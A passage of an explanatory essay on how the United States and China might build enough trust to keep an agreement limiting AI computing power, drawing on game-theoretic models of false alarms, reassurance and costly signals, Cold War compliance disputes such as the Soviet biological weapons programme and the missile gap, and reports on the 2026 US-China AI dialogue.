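Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% makes breakdowns much rarer, but hardly reduces the time the states spend in them. When inspectors rarely make mistakes, an alarm is strong evidence of cheating, so the states take a long time to see an accident as a likely explanation. Reducing mistrust as well has a much larger effect. If each state starts out 99% confident in the other and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a false alarm leaves it about 50% confident, and a breakdown lasts only one round.

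Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that cycles still occur if the states remember any fixed number of past observations. Cycles also occur if the states don't know how many rounds have passed, but cooperation then resumes at random times. The paper illustrates the cycles with Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought repeated civil wars from 1851 until hard-line leaders negotiated a power-sharing agreement in 1957. The example is consistent with the model but doesn't test it, since exhaustion or changes in leadership could also have ended the wars.

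Governments keep archives, so assuming a one-round memory is unrealistic. But an archive doesn't record what the other side thought it saw, and two sides often disagree about who started a conflict. In the 2014 model, a state that learned its own action had set off the breakdown would realise that its rival's breaches revealed nothing, and would start complying again.

### Breakdowns when nobody has cheated

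Some agreements can't work without breakdowns after false alarms, even though such breakdowns are failures in these models. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. No firm can see how much the others produce. Each sees only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces but also when demand is weak.

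In Green and Porter's model, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume restraint. In equilibrium nobody overproduces, and everybody knows that a low price must result from weak demand. They compete anyway, because if they ignored low prices, a firm could overproduce without consequences and the restraint would collapse. In one example, a cartel that checks prices weekly returns to competition about once a year, for ten weeks each time. Green and Porter believed that American railways in the 1880s had behaved much like this.

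The same logic applies to a compute agreement when T is larger than C. Suppose that in each round C = 10, T = 16 and P = 4, that both sides see every alarm, and that they value later rounds as much as the current one. With 50% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, a breach raises the chance of an alarm by 45 percentage points. The violator gains 6 from the breach. Allowing for the false alarms that would interrupt the agreement anyway, the violator loses about 15.7 from a three-round suspension, and 45% of that is 7.0, which is more than the gain. A two-round suspension takes away only 10.9, and 45% of that is 4.9, which is too little to deter a breach. The suspension must therefore last three rounds, and the agreement will be suspended 13% of the time even if both states always comply.

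If C is larger than T, as in an assurance game, two states that trust each other don't need this threat and can overlook an isolated alarm. In Gan's example, T is larger than C, so a country known to overlook alarms would invite breaches.

The comparison with a cartel is limited because firms can go back to their old output after a price war, whereas a state that trains more powerful AI systems during a three-month suspension keeps them when the agreement resumes. Each false alarm could therefore permanently damage what the agreement protects, unless the suspension covers only things the parties can reverse.

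### Can messages end a breakdown?

A state that has seen an alarm might try to reassure its rival before the situation gets worse. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025, preprint) adds private messages to a model like that of *Cycles of Conflict*. In the preprint's basic model, free messages achieve nothing because a violator also wants its rival to comply and will send the same reassurance. A message can persuade only if the sender gives something up to send it and violators don't imitate it too often.

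In their equilibrium, a willing state reassures its rival only after an alarm, and only some of the time. Suppose the payoffs are 10, 8, 4 and 0, and the state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is willing. If sending the reassuring message lowers the state's payoff by more than 3, the message isn't worth sending. If it lowers the payoff by less than about 1.3, a state that sends it will breach anyway. Between those values, the state complies after sending the message, and its rival sometimes complies too.

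Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that private messages make breakdowns less likely to start but do not shorten them. They calculate that a breakdown ends only when a state mistakes a breach for compliance, so at an error rate of 5% it lasts 20 rounds on average. Their conclusion that messages do not shorten breakdowns is doubtful, because the proof covers only messages that require so little sacrifice that the sender still breaches afterwards. The paper's own figure shows no reduction in breakdowns from these messages, and a rival that knew the sender would breach would have no reason to comply in response. Messages that require enough sacrifice for the sender to comply afterwards should help to end breakdowns as well as prevent them, because a state can also send one during a breakdown.

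Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also consider what happens if messages sometimes leak. If the public learns that a reassurance led both sides to comply, later leaders can be sure that both states are willing to comply, and peace becomes permanent. If the public learns that a reassurance failed, everyone may come to expect future attempts to fail, making the breakdown permanent. This isn't inevitable, since a leaked failure doesn't prove that either state is a violator. They recommend public pledges if audiences are likely to respond well to a first success, and private channels otherwise.

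This is consistent with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's finding that public signals help trust to recover, because "public" in their survey only means that both states know what the other has seen. A joint commission that shared every inspection result with both governments, but not with the press, would meet that condition without creating a public record of failed talks.

### Alarm thresholds, joint review and resumption

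The parties can choose how much evidence should trigger an alarm. The table shows three possible settings for a government that is 90% confident before the inspection. The detection and false-alarm rates are assumptions.

| Setting | Breaches that raise an alarm | Complying rivals that raise an alarm | Confidence after an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in 12 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 0.5% | 13% | 6% |
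| Medium | 50% | 5% | 47% | 46% |
| Sensitive | 80% | 30% | 77% | 99% |

A sensitive alarm does little damage to trust, so it is easy to ignore, but a violator won't be deterred by alarms that its rival ignores. A strict alarm will almost certainly get a response, but it misses most breaches.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky report three conditions under which a fixed threshold, or "tripwire", can deter. A complying state must rarely cross it, while a slightly larger violation must make crossing it much more likely. Both sides must see when it has been crossed, and both must care enough about the future. Both sides need to see the crossing because a state that expects its rival to comply will be tempted to dismiss a bad reading as bad luck. If nobody else can see the reading, it can do so undetected, and the threshold no longer deters anyone.

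More detailed evidence doesn't always help either. If inspectors start to separate "probable" from "certain" breaches, a government that used to respond to every alarm might stop responding to the probable ones, and its rival would then have more reason to cheat. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also describe a model with several possible attackers, in which blaming the wrong one can be worse than missing an attack. An agreement with many members would face this problem if inspectors found a secret data centre in a third country and couldn't tell who was using it.

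A second inspection before anyone responds can improve on all three settings. Suppose that after a medium alarm, both sides examine the site together using a method that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. If the review finds nothing, confidence in the rival returns from 47% to 90%. If it confirms the alarm, confidence falls to 1%. Together, the two stages still catch 45% of breaches, but they produce a false alarm in only 1 of 2,000 inspections of a complying rival. This works only if the two methods make independent mistakes, since a second look at the same misleading power data would probably repeat the first error. The review also uses up part of the response window, so each side would need more confidence in the other before complying.

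In a joint review, each side also learns what the other has seen, which prevents the misunderstanding behind the permanent breakdown. The review would have to end with a shared written finding so that later leaders would know how the dispute started. If the parties couldn't agree on a finding, each could at least record what the other claimed to have seen.

Governments should agree on rules for resuming compliance before the first alarm. In Green and Porter's model, firms know in advance when restraint will resume, so none has to interpret another's first move. A suspension with a fixed end date would give governments the same advantage. They could also resume one at a time, with the state that set off the alarm complying first under inspection. A state needs less confidence to comply if it moves first, as long as it can count on its rival to read the move correctly. The state that set off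 a false alarm is also well placed to go first, because it knows its rival may have breached only in response.

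## How can a state raise its rival's confidence?

Rules for resuming an agreement after a false alarm depend on the two governments having had some trust in each other beforehand. If they had too little, one of them must give the other a reason to expect compliance, and the easiest way to try is to promise to comply.

### Talk

A promise to comply is weak evidence by itself. As in Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, a state committed to violating the agreement also wants its rival to comply, so it will make the same promise.

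Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium of their fear-spiral model in which talk is informative, because some states also want something else. A willing complier wants to know what its rival is going to do, so that it can do the same. A committed violator has no use for this information, since it will breach in either case. Before the two states act, each sends either a conciliatory or an aggressive message, and what it sends depends on c, its cost of breaching:

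- "Very tough" states have the lowest costs. They include all committed violators and the willing compliers most like them. They send a conciliatory message and then breach.
- "Fairly tough" states are willing compliers with somewhat higher costs. They send an aggressive message.
- "Peaceable" states have the highest costs. They send a conciliatory message and comply if they receive one.

If both messages are aggressive, both states comply, because only states willing to comply send that message. If the messages differ, both breach. If both are conciliatory, peaceable states comply and very tough ones exploit them.

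A fairly tough state can, surprisingly, show good faith by sounding aggressive. It then always knows what its rival will do next, so the rival cannot exploit it, but it ends up in a mutual breach more often. A peaceable state is too averse to breaching to accept that, and would rather risk meeting a violator.

This stops the fear spiral by removing a band of states from the middle of the chain. A peaceable state that receives a conciliatory message knows that its rival is either much tougher than the states in that band or more reluctant to breach than any of them, so doubt cannot spread gradually along the chain.

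The table gives the solutions to their equations for the earlier example, in which d = 1, M = 0.9 and every state breaches if the two sides can't talk.

| Committed violators | Very tough, including violators | Fairly tough | Peaceable | Pairs in which both comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | no such equilibrium | | | 0% |
| 5.6% | 26% | 13% | 61% | 39% |
| 1.1% | 20% | 4% | 76% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 90% | 82% |

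The result requires committed violators to be rare. In this example, the equilibrium disappears when they exceed about 10% of possible rivals, and even at 1%, two in five pairs fail to cooperate. Both governments must also understand the messages in the same unusual way, and ignoring each other's messages is also an equilibrium. The result shows that talk can work in principle, but it would be hard to persuade a foreign ministry to treat a rival's threats as evidence of good faith.

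Talk can also reduce confidence. Baliga and Sjöström argue that a third party who wants a conflict can worsen the fear spiral with words or symbolic acts. Their example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada and derail the Israeli-Palestinian peace process.

### Moving first

A state can also comply before its rival does and let the rival see it. Since a first mover that breaches gets P and not T, it compares P with pC + (1 − p)S, where p is the probability that the rival is a willing complier. Complying is worthwhile if

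p ≥ (P − S) / (C − S).

With the payoffs 10, 8, 4 and 0, this gives the 40% mentioned earlier. If S is −12, the first mover needs 73% confidence, compared with 89% when both choose at once. T no longer appears in the formula because the first mover can't exploit a rival that sees a breach and responds to it. The rival needs no confidence because it can see what the first mover has done.

This works only if the rival can see the step. Suppose the rival would notice a breach by the first mover with probability v and would otherwise assume compliance. The first mover then needs a confidence of

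(P − S) / [(C − S) − (1 − v)(T − P)].

With the same payoffs, this figure is 50% if the rival would notice half of all breaches, and 67% if it would notice none. The rival must also be able to respond to a breach. If it has already committed itself, or would need years to restart its own programme, a first mover that breaches gets close to T. Halting construction of a large data centre might meet both conditions, but ending a line of secret research would not, because the rival couldn't see it.

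A visible first step also doesn't show whether a state would cheat in secret. Suppose the first mover's T is 12, so it would cheat if it could do so unseen. Since T isn't in the formula, it still complies at 40% confidence, exactly as a willing complier would, and its rival can't tell from the step alone which kind of state it is facing.

### Kydd's reassurance game

A state needs a costly signal to reveal its intentions, one that a trustworthy state will send and an untrustworthy one won't imitate. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) shows in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation.

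In Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, the game has these payoffs:

| | C | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing complier | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Committed violator | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Willing compliers and violators lose the same amount if a rival exploits them, but only violators gain by exploiting a rival. Trust, written t, is the probability that the rival is a willing complier. If the game is played once, a willing complier complies only if t is at least 50%, the required confidence for these payoffs. If t is lower, both types breach.

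In Kydd's solution, the states play the game twice. He multiplies all the first-round payoffs by a number α, which sets how important that round is compared with the second. Both states choose, see each other's choices, and then choose again at full stakes.

For reassurance to succeed, violators must reveal themselves by breaching in the first round. A violator that complies there to win its rival's trust does worse by α, whatever its rival does. In return, it gets to exploit a willing rival in the second round, which is worth 2t on average. It will therefore breach straight away if α is above 2t. A willing complier that complies in the first round gains α if its rival is willing and loses α if not, and also gains 2t on average from cooperating in the second round. It will take the risk if

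α(2t − 1) + 2t ≥ 0,

which always holds if t is at least 50%. Otherwise α must be no more than 2t/(1 − 2t).

If trust is 33%, for example, the two states could not cooperate in a single round. Suppose there are two rounds and the first matters as much as the second (α = 1). A willing complier then expects 0.67 over both rounds from complying at the start and 0.33 from breaching, while a violator expects 0.33 from complying and 0.67 from breaching. Each type's first move therefore reveals it, and two willing compliers go on to cooperate. If the first round matters only a fifth as much as the second (α = 0.2), violators imitate willing compliers. If it matters three times as much (α = 3), willing compliers don't dare to comply.

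| Trust at the start | Least important first round that works (α) | Most important first round that works (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.0204 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2 |
| 45% | 0.90 | 9 |
| 50% | 1 | no limit |

For every level of trust above zero, there is a value of α that works. In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd therefore concludes that states that only want security can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But at 10% trust, the most important first round that works is only 25% more important than the least important one that works, and at 1% trust the difference is 2%. No government could measure the importance of an arms limit that precisely. This is the "Goldilocks problem" raised by offensive realists, who believe that states must assume the worst about each other. They argue that a concession big enough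 to be convincing will usually be too dangerous to make.

As in the other simultaneous games, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to breach in both rounds. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside because he thinks states with enough trust to cooperate would not realistically settle on it.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applies the theory to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Kydd identifies the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 as the first important costly signal of Soviet intentions. Gorbachev then took steps to withdraw from Europe, many of them unilateral, which an expansionist leader would not have taken. In Kydd's account, these steps gradually persuaded even very suspicious Western observers that Soviet aims were not expansionist.

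Western trust in Gorbachev had begun to rise before the treaty, so the treaty may have been partly a result of that trust as well as a cause of it. Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 and was already loosening censorship. By late 1987 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was treating his domestic reforms as a sign that arms talks could succeed. Gorbachev arguably also had to trust Ronald Reagan already to accept the treaty's strict inspections.

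Soviet economic weakness is another possible explanation. If the Soviet Union could no longer afford the competition, an expansionist leader might have retreated too, and the concessions would then be weak evidence of Gorbachev's aims. The model can't settle the question because it has so many equilibria that almost any sequence of events would fit one.

Domestic reforms may also escape the Goldilocks problem. Freeing a dissident isn't disastrous if the rival offers nothing in return, so a government can do it even when it trusts its rival very little. The rival learns something from such a step only if it believes that leaders who want reform at home are also more likely to want cooperation abroad. Many of Reagan's officials came to believe this about Gorbachev, but the connection won't be as clear for every reform.

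### Reassurance in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's game on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates. In 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games, the computer paired subjects at random and made each one a willing complier or a violator. Subjects knew their own type and the chance that their partner was a willing complier, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round's importance, α, ranged from 0.2 to 2. In the second round, a willing complier earned $1 for mutual compliance, $0.67 for exploiting a partner, $0.33 for mutual breach and nothing for being exploited. A violator earned $0.67 for mutual compliance and $1 for exploiting a partner, and the same amounts as a willing complier otherwise. Between rounds, subjects also guessed their partner's type and said how sure they were.

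Subjects responded to the stakes as the theory predicts. When α was 0.2, willing compliers made up less than 60% of those who complied in the first round. When α was 2, they made up nearly 85%, but far fewer subjects complied. Cooperation in the second round was therefore most common when the first round was moderately important.

But there was much less cooperation than the theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every pair of willing compliers should have cooperated in the second round. With the three levels of trust pooled, the cooperation rate never rose much above 40%, and at the highest level of trust it peaked at 54%. At the lowest level, 60–80% of these pairs failed to cooperate even with middling stakes. The theory partly predicts this, since a narrower range of stakes works when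 trust is low, but the result still counts against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust need not prevent cooperation.

Subjects lost money by being cautious. At the highest trust level with α = 0.6, willing compliers who complied in the first round earned $0.91 on average, while those who breached earned $0.65. Across all the conditions in which willing compliers should have complied at the start, given how others were playing, 43% of them breached. Those who breached also learned less about their partners. After a partner complied, their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had complied themselves, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%.

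Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait some people have, not a rational response to uncertainty. They concede that policymakers might reason better than students, but the students knew the payoffs and the chance of meeting a violator exactly, which no government does. A government designing a first step should probably expect even a trustworthy rival to respond less generously than theory suggests.

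### When a violator has more to gain by waiting

Kydd's condition may fail if the untrustworthy state expects an enormous prize later. Patell and Guest (2026) study a case of this kind in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They consider how the United States could keep its adversaries from attacking first by convincing them that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage from AI to threaten their survival. The United States would restrain its use of powerful AI, but not necessarily its development of the technology. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is achievable, but argue that an adversary's fear of it could itself be dangerous.

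Their model has a restrained and an aggressive type of American government. Suppose, for illustration, that a preventive war would leave each side worse off by 5, and that exploiting the advantage is worth 20 to the aggressive type and nothing to the restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 5 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 25, because it would both avoid the war and exploit the advantage. It can therefore copy any sacrifice that a restrained government would make. This is why Patell and Guest find that a state can't demonstrate restraint through sunk costs, which it bears whatever it does later, or through instalment costs, which it bears over time.

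The two-round game fails for the same reason. If exploiting a trusting rival in the second round is worth G to a violator instead of 2, the violator will imitate a willing complier unless α is at least Gt. Willing compliers still won't risk an α above 2t/(1 − 2t), so no first round works if G is more than 2/(1 − 2t). That limit is 6 at 33% trust and 2.5 at 10%. When the later prize is much larger than anything at stake now, good behaviour now is weak evidence that a state is a willing complier. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

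They are more optimistic about commitments that hurt only a state that breaks them. In the example, if breaking its word lowered the United States' payoff by at least 20, even an aggressive government would keep its word, and adversaries would not need to know which type of government they faced. A public promise alone probably wouldn't carry such a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that dominated the world might not care about its reputation.

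One of their more speculative ideas is to put AI chips in escrow. The United States would keep many chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. But the chips would have to be valuable enough that the threat of losing them would deter an aggressive government, and a government with such an advantage might be able to take them back by force.

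Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A signal that accurately shows what today's leaders want doesn't guarantee what their successors will want, or what the same leaders will want once they have far more power. Patell and Guest suggest continual diplomacy as a partial remedy, since it keeps providing new evidence. They also warn that some signals could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were close.

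Reassuring an adversary is easier if it also doubts that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would get it. Suppose an adversary would attack only if it saw more than a 10% chance of being overwhelmed. It thinks there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 70% chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 10.5% chance of being overwhelmed, which is just above the threshold. Persuading the adversary to lower the last figure to 50% would reduce the total to 7.5%, which is enough to prevent an attack, even though the adversary would still see an even chance of the United States abusing its power.

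A credible promise of this kind would also help a compute agreement. Falling behind would no longer threaten the other side's survival, which would raise its S and lower the confidence it needs to comply.

### Signals in a compute agreement

Before any limits take effect, the parties could inspect each other's chips to establish a baseline. Having too many chips would not yet be a violation, so a government could declare a secret data centre without admitting to a breach. A government that plans to cheat would have to either reveal its hidden chips or risk being caught in a lie.

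Cooperating with such an inspection would probably raise confidence only a little. Suppose 90% of willing compliers would grant full access, with the rest refusing in order to protect military secrets, and 60% of violators would grant it because they think their hidden sites are safe. If a rival starts at 50% confidence, access raises it to 60%, but refusal lowers it to 20%. If only 30% of violators would take the risk, access raises confidence to 75%, enough for a state that needs 67%. These percentages are assumptions, but a baseline inspection is probably more useful when the other side has its own intelligence to check the declarations against.

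A state could go further and open its own sites before its rival agrees to do the same. This helps even if it reveals nothing about the state's intentions, because the state then has less to gain by cheating and both sides need less confidence to cooperate. But a state gives up little by opening its declared sites if it plans to cheat in hidden ones. A state that is ahead also gives up more by opening its sites, since a rival could learn more from its data centres, so its offer is likely to be more convincing than the same offer from a state that is behind.

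The parties could also introduce the limits in stages, as Kydd's theory suggests. The early stages must require real restraint. A cap above the computing power that anyone plans to use is equivalent to an α near zero, and a state that intends to cheat would also comply with it. A better first stage might prohibit something both sides could do now and would like to do, such as a larger training run. If one side cheated, the other should be able to make up the loss within months.

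Dividing an agreement into stages also limits what a state loses if its rival cheats. With the payoffs 10, 8, 4 and 0, a state that complies while its rival breaches loses 4 compared with breaching too. If the parties divide the agreement into five equal steps and stop at the first breach, it loses only 0.8. They can also take turns, with one side completing each step and the other following once it has confirmed that the first side did so. The first mover then needs less confidence, and both sides can reconsider at every step.

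Inspections during the early stages add evidence. With the detection and false-alarm rates used earlier (50% and 5%), two clean reports raise a government's confidence from 50% to 78%. But this assumes that a violator would already be cheating. A patient violator would comply with the early stages and produce the same clean reports. It has good reason to wait if AI is becoming more powerful, because the same amount of computing power may be worth far more to it at the last step than at the first. Cheating could therefore be more tempting at later steps even if all five involve the same number of chips. To keep the temptation level, the parties would have to make the later steps smaller or ensure that inspectors were more likely to catch a breach by then.

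## Have states judged their rivals correctly, and what do Washington and Beijing expect now?

A government that misjudges its rival may breach an agreement that would have held, or keep one the rival is already breaking. Historians can sometimes find out what leaders believed and whether they were right, but seldom whether a different belief would have changed what those leaders did.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

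Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969 without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, with no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, but at about the same time its leaders approved a new and much larger weapons programme. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in 1974, hid much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it only in 1992.

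The breach would fit the model if Soviet leaders thought the United States was cheating and would otherwise have wanted to comply. They had some grounds for suspicion, since nobody could check Nixon's renunciation. American intelligence also deliberately encouraged it. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and arms control negotiator, reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000 that double agents had fed Moscow false information about a secret American programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed in such a programme and had used that belief to justify his own work.

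The suspicion was essentially false. The United States destroyed its stocks by 1973, with one known exception. A Senate committee revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against the president's orders.

It is much less clear whether the false suspicion caused the breach. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) traces the new programme largely to lobbying by scientists, above all Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The scientists argued that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapon and that Soviet biology had fallen behind the West. Military money would also help their laboratories catch up. This argument would have appealed just as much to a leader who was sure the Americans were complying.

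Alibek's account of a visit to the United States in December 1991 also suggests that fear was not the main motive. He toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and came away convinced that the American programme had ended. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying that it continued, so they were probably not waiting for reassurance.

The record of the Politburo's reasoning is still closed, so the deception Garthoff describes may have mattered more than this suggests. Soviet leaders may also have sincerely believed that the Americans were cheating, but been ready to build the weapons even without that belief. They would then count as committed violators in the model, and correcting their false belief would not have saved the convention.

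### What the Americans suspected

American officials correctly came to suspect the Soviet Union of breaching the convention. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The convention offered little help because complaints had to go to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. But when he and his colleagues were able to investigate in the 1990s, they showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

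Meselson was also the leading critic of another American accusation, and this time he was probably right. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins in Southeast Asia, where refugees had described a "yellow rain". Meselson and others argued that the yellow spots were wild honeybee droppings, and most scientists who have studied the samples now agree. Within three years, the United States had made both a true accusation and a probably false one against the Soviet Union.

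The United States did not respond by building biological weapons. In an assurance game, a state that expects a breach does best to breach too, so American payoffs did not fit that game. Nixon had concluded that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a biological attack, which made biological weapons worth little to the United States even if the Soviet Union had them. Complying while the Soviet Union cheated (S) was therefore no worse for the United States than both sides cheating (P). The United States behaved as an unconditional complier, which left the violator unpunished, as in Balsgaard's repeated game.

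The same reasoning would hold for a compute agreement only if a government thought it could tolerate a rival's lead in AI. A nuclear power might think so unless it feared that advanced AI would undermine its ability to retaliate.

The case also qualifies the story of how Gorbachev reassured the West. The Soviet programme continued throughout his time in office, even as Western leaders grew more confident in him. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the programme's size, and the American and British governments then pressed Gorbachev about it in private. The two governments seem to have been right about his general aims but, until Pasechnik defected, badly mistaken about how far the Soviet Union was complying with this agreement.

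### The missile gap

The American belief in a "missile gap" led to an arms build-up at a time when no treaty limited these missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Their September 1961 estimate was 10 to 25 launchers, and the real number was probably about half a dozen.

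The early estimates largely described what Soviet factories could produce, because analysts had little evidence of actual production. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made matters worse by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy did, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in the 1960 presidential election.

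President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but would not reveal the U-2 photographs that supported his view. Even so, the alarm after Sputnik contributed to his decisions to speed up American missile programmes and to place shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey.

Belief in a missile gap explains less of the build-up that followed. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and satellite photographs confirmed this within months. The administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. If fear of the Soviet force had been the only reason for the build-up, the new evidence should have ended it. In *Politics and Force Levels*, Desmond Ball (1980) attributes the size of the build-up largely to domestic politics, including Kennedy's campaign commitments and the Air Force's demands.

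The Americans overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but they may have been right about how many it wanted. The first Soviet ICBM was cumbersome and expensive, so the Soviet Union built few and waited for better designs. By about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. The American build-up was probably one reason, along with the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet military's own ambitions.

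### Why the cases give no rate of error

The table sets out the four suspicions.

| Suspicion | Main evidence at the time | True? | Did it cause a breach or build-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet: the United States kept a biological weapons programme | No way to check; false reports from double agents | No, apart from a small CIA stock | Possibly in part |
| American: the Soviet Union kept one too | The Sverdlovsk outbreak, then defectors | Yes | No |
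| American: Soviet allies used toxins in Asia | Refugees' accounts and a few samples | Probably not | No |
| American: the Soviet Union led in ICBMs | Missile tests, boasts, estimates of factory capacity | No | In part |

Only one of these four suspicions was true, but that doesn't show that suspicions are usually false. Even if the four were a random sample, they would be compatible with the share of suspicions that are true being anywhere between about 1% and 81%. They aren't a random sample, because people remember these suspicions either for something dramatic that followed or because the truth eventually came out. Historians have little evidence about suspicions that a government never acted on and that were never proved right or wrong, and none about violations that nobody has discovered.

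The cases also show why true and false suspicions need different remedies. Satellite photographs corrected the false belief in a missile gap, and a complying government can offer such evidence about itself. But American openness would not have stopped a Soviet leadership that simply wanted the weapons. Only a greater chance of being caught, a penalty or a loss of interest in the weapons could have stopped it.

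The wrong remedy is dangerous because concessions give a violator more time, and threats give a willing complier a reason to fear attack. In 1980 an American official could not tell from the Soviet denial whether Moscow was a violator or a willing complier. Inspections clear compliers and expose violators, but the convention did not provide for them.

### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have no agreement to limit computing power, so neither can yet suspect the other of breaking one. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to talk about AI. The first round took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

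During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. Each side promises to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The most visible difference is that the American text uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

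Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, described their aims in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share ways of testing advanced models before release, alert each other directly to serious incidents, and guard against misunderstanding between their systems. Neither these aims nor the September announcements of the dialogue include a limit on computing power.

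A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement covered who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An alert could help prevent a breakdown that begins when one side sees something alarming and the other doesn't know it, but only if both sides know who received the message and what they are expected to do next.

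Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This is the closest the talks have come to a rule that either side could break. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

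A rule like this is very hard to verify, since a foreign inspector can't see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. It might hold anyway if each government wants its own commanders in control whatever the other does. In that case neither needs to trust the other, and the rule's success would be weak evidence that they could keep a limit each was tempted to break.

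The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, and the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What American officials and analysts expect

American officials talk more about winning than about whether China would keep its word. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" and then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump also said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

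In the model, these remarks are mostly about payoffs. A government that really believed the winner would take everything would put T far above C and be a committed violator. The remarks may be aimed at voters and investors, but officials in Beijing also hear them.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the most direct case that China would cheat. Their article, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that Beijing favours AI arms control for two reasons. First, it intends to break the rules. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. Second, China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They add that inspectors could not verify limits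 on AI, because the same model can do legal work in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon.

If they are right, China is a committed violator and would not be cheating out of fear. Their argument implies that Beijing can be almost certain of American compliance, so American reassurance would be useless. They recommend that the United States deny China chips and chip-making technology and develop AI as quickly as possible.

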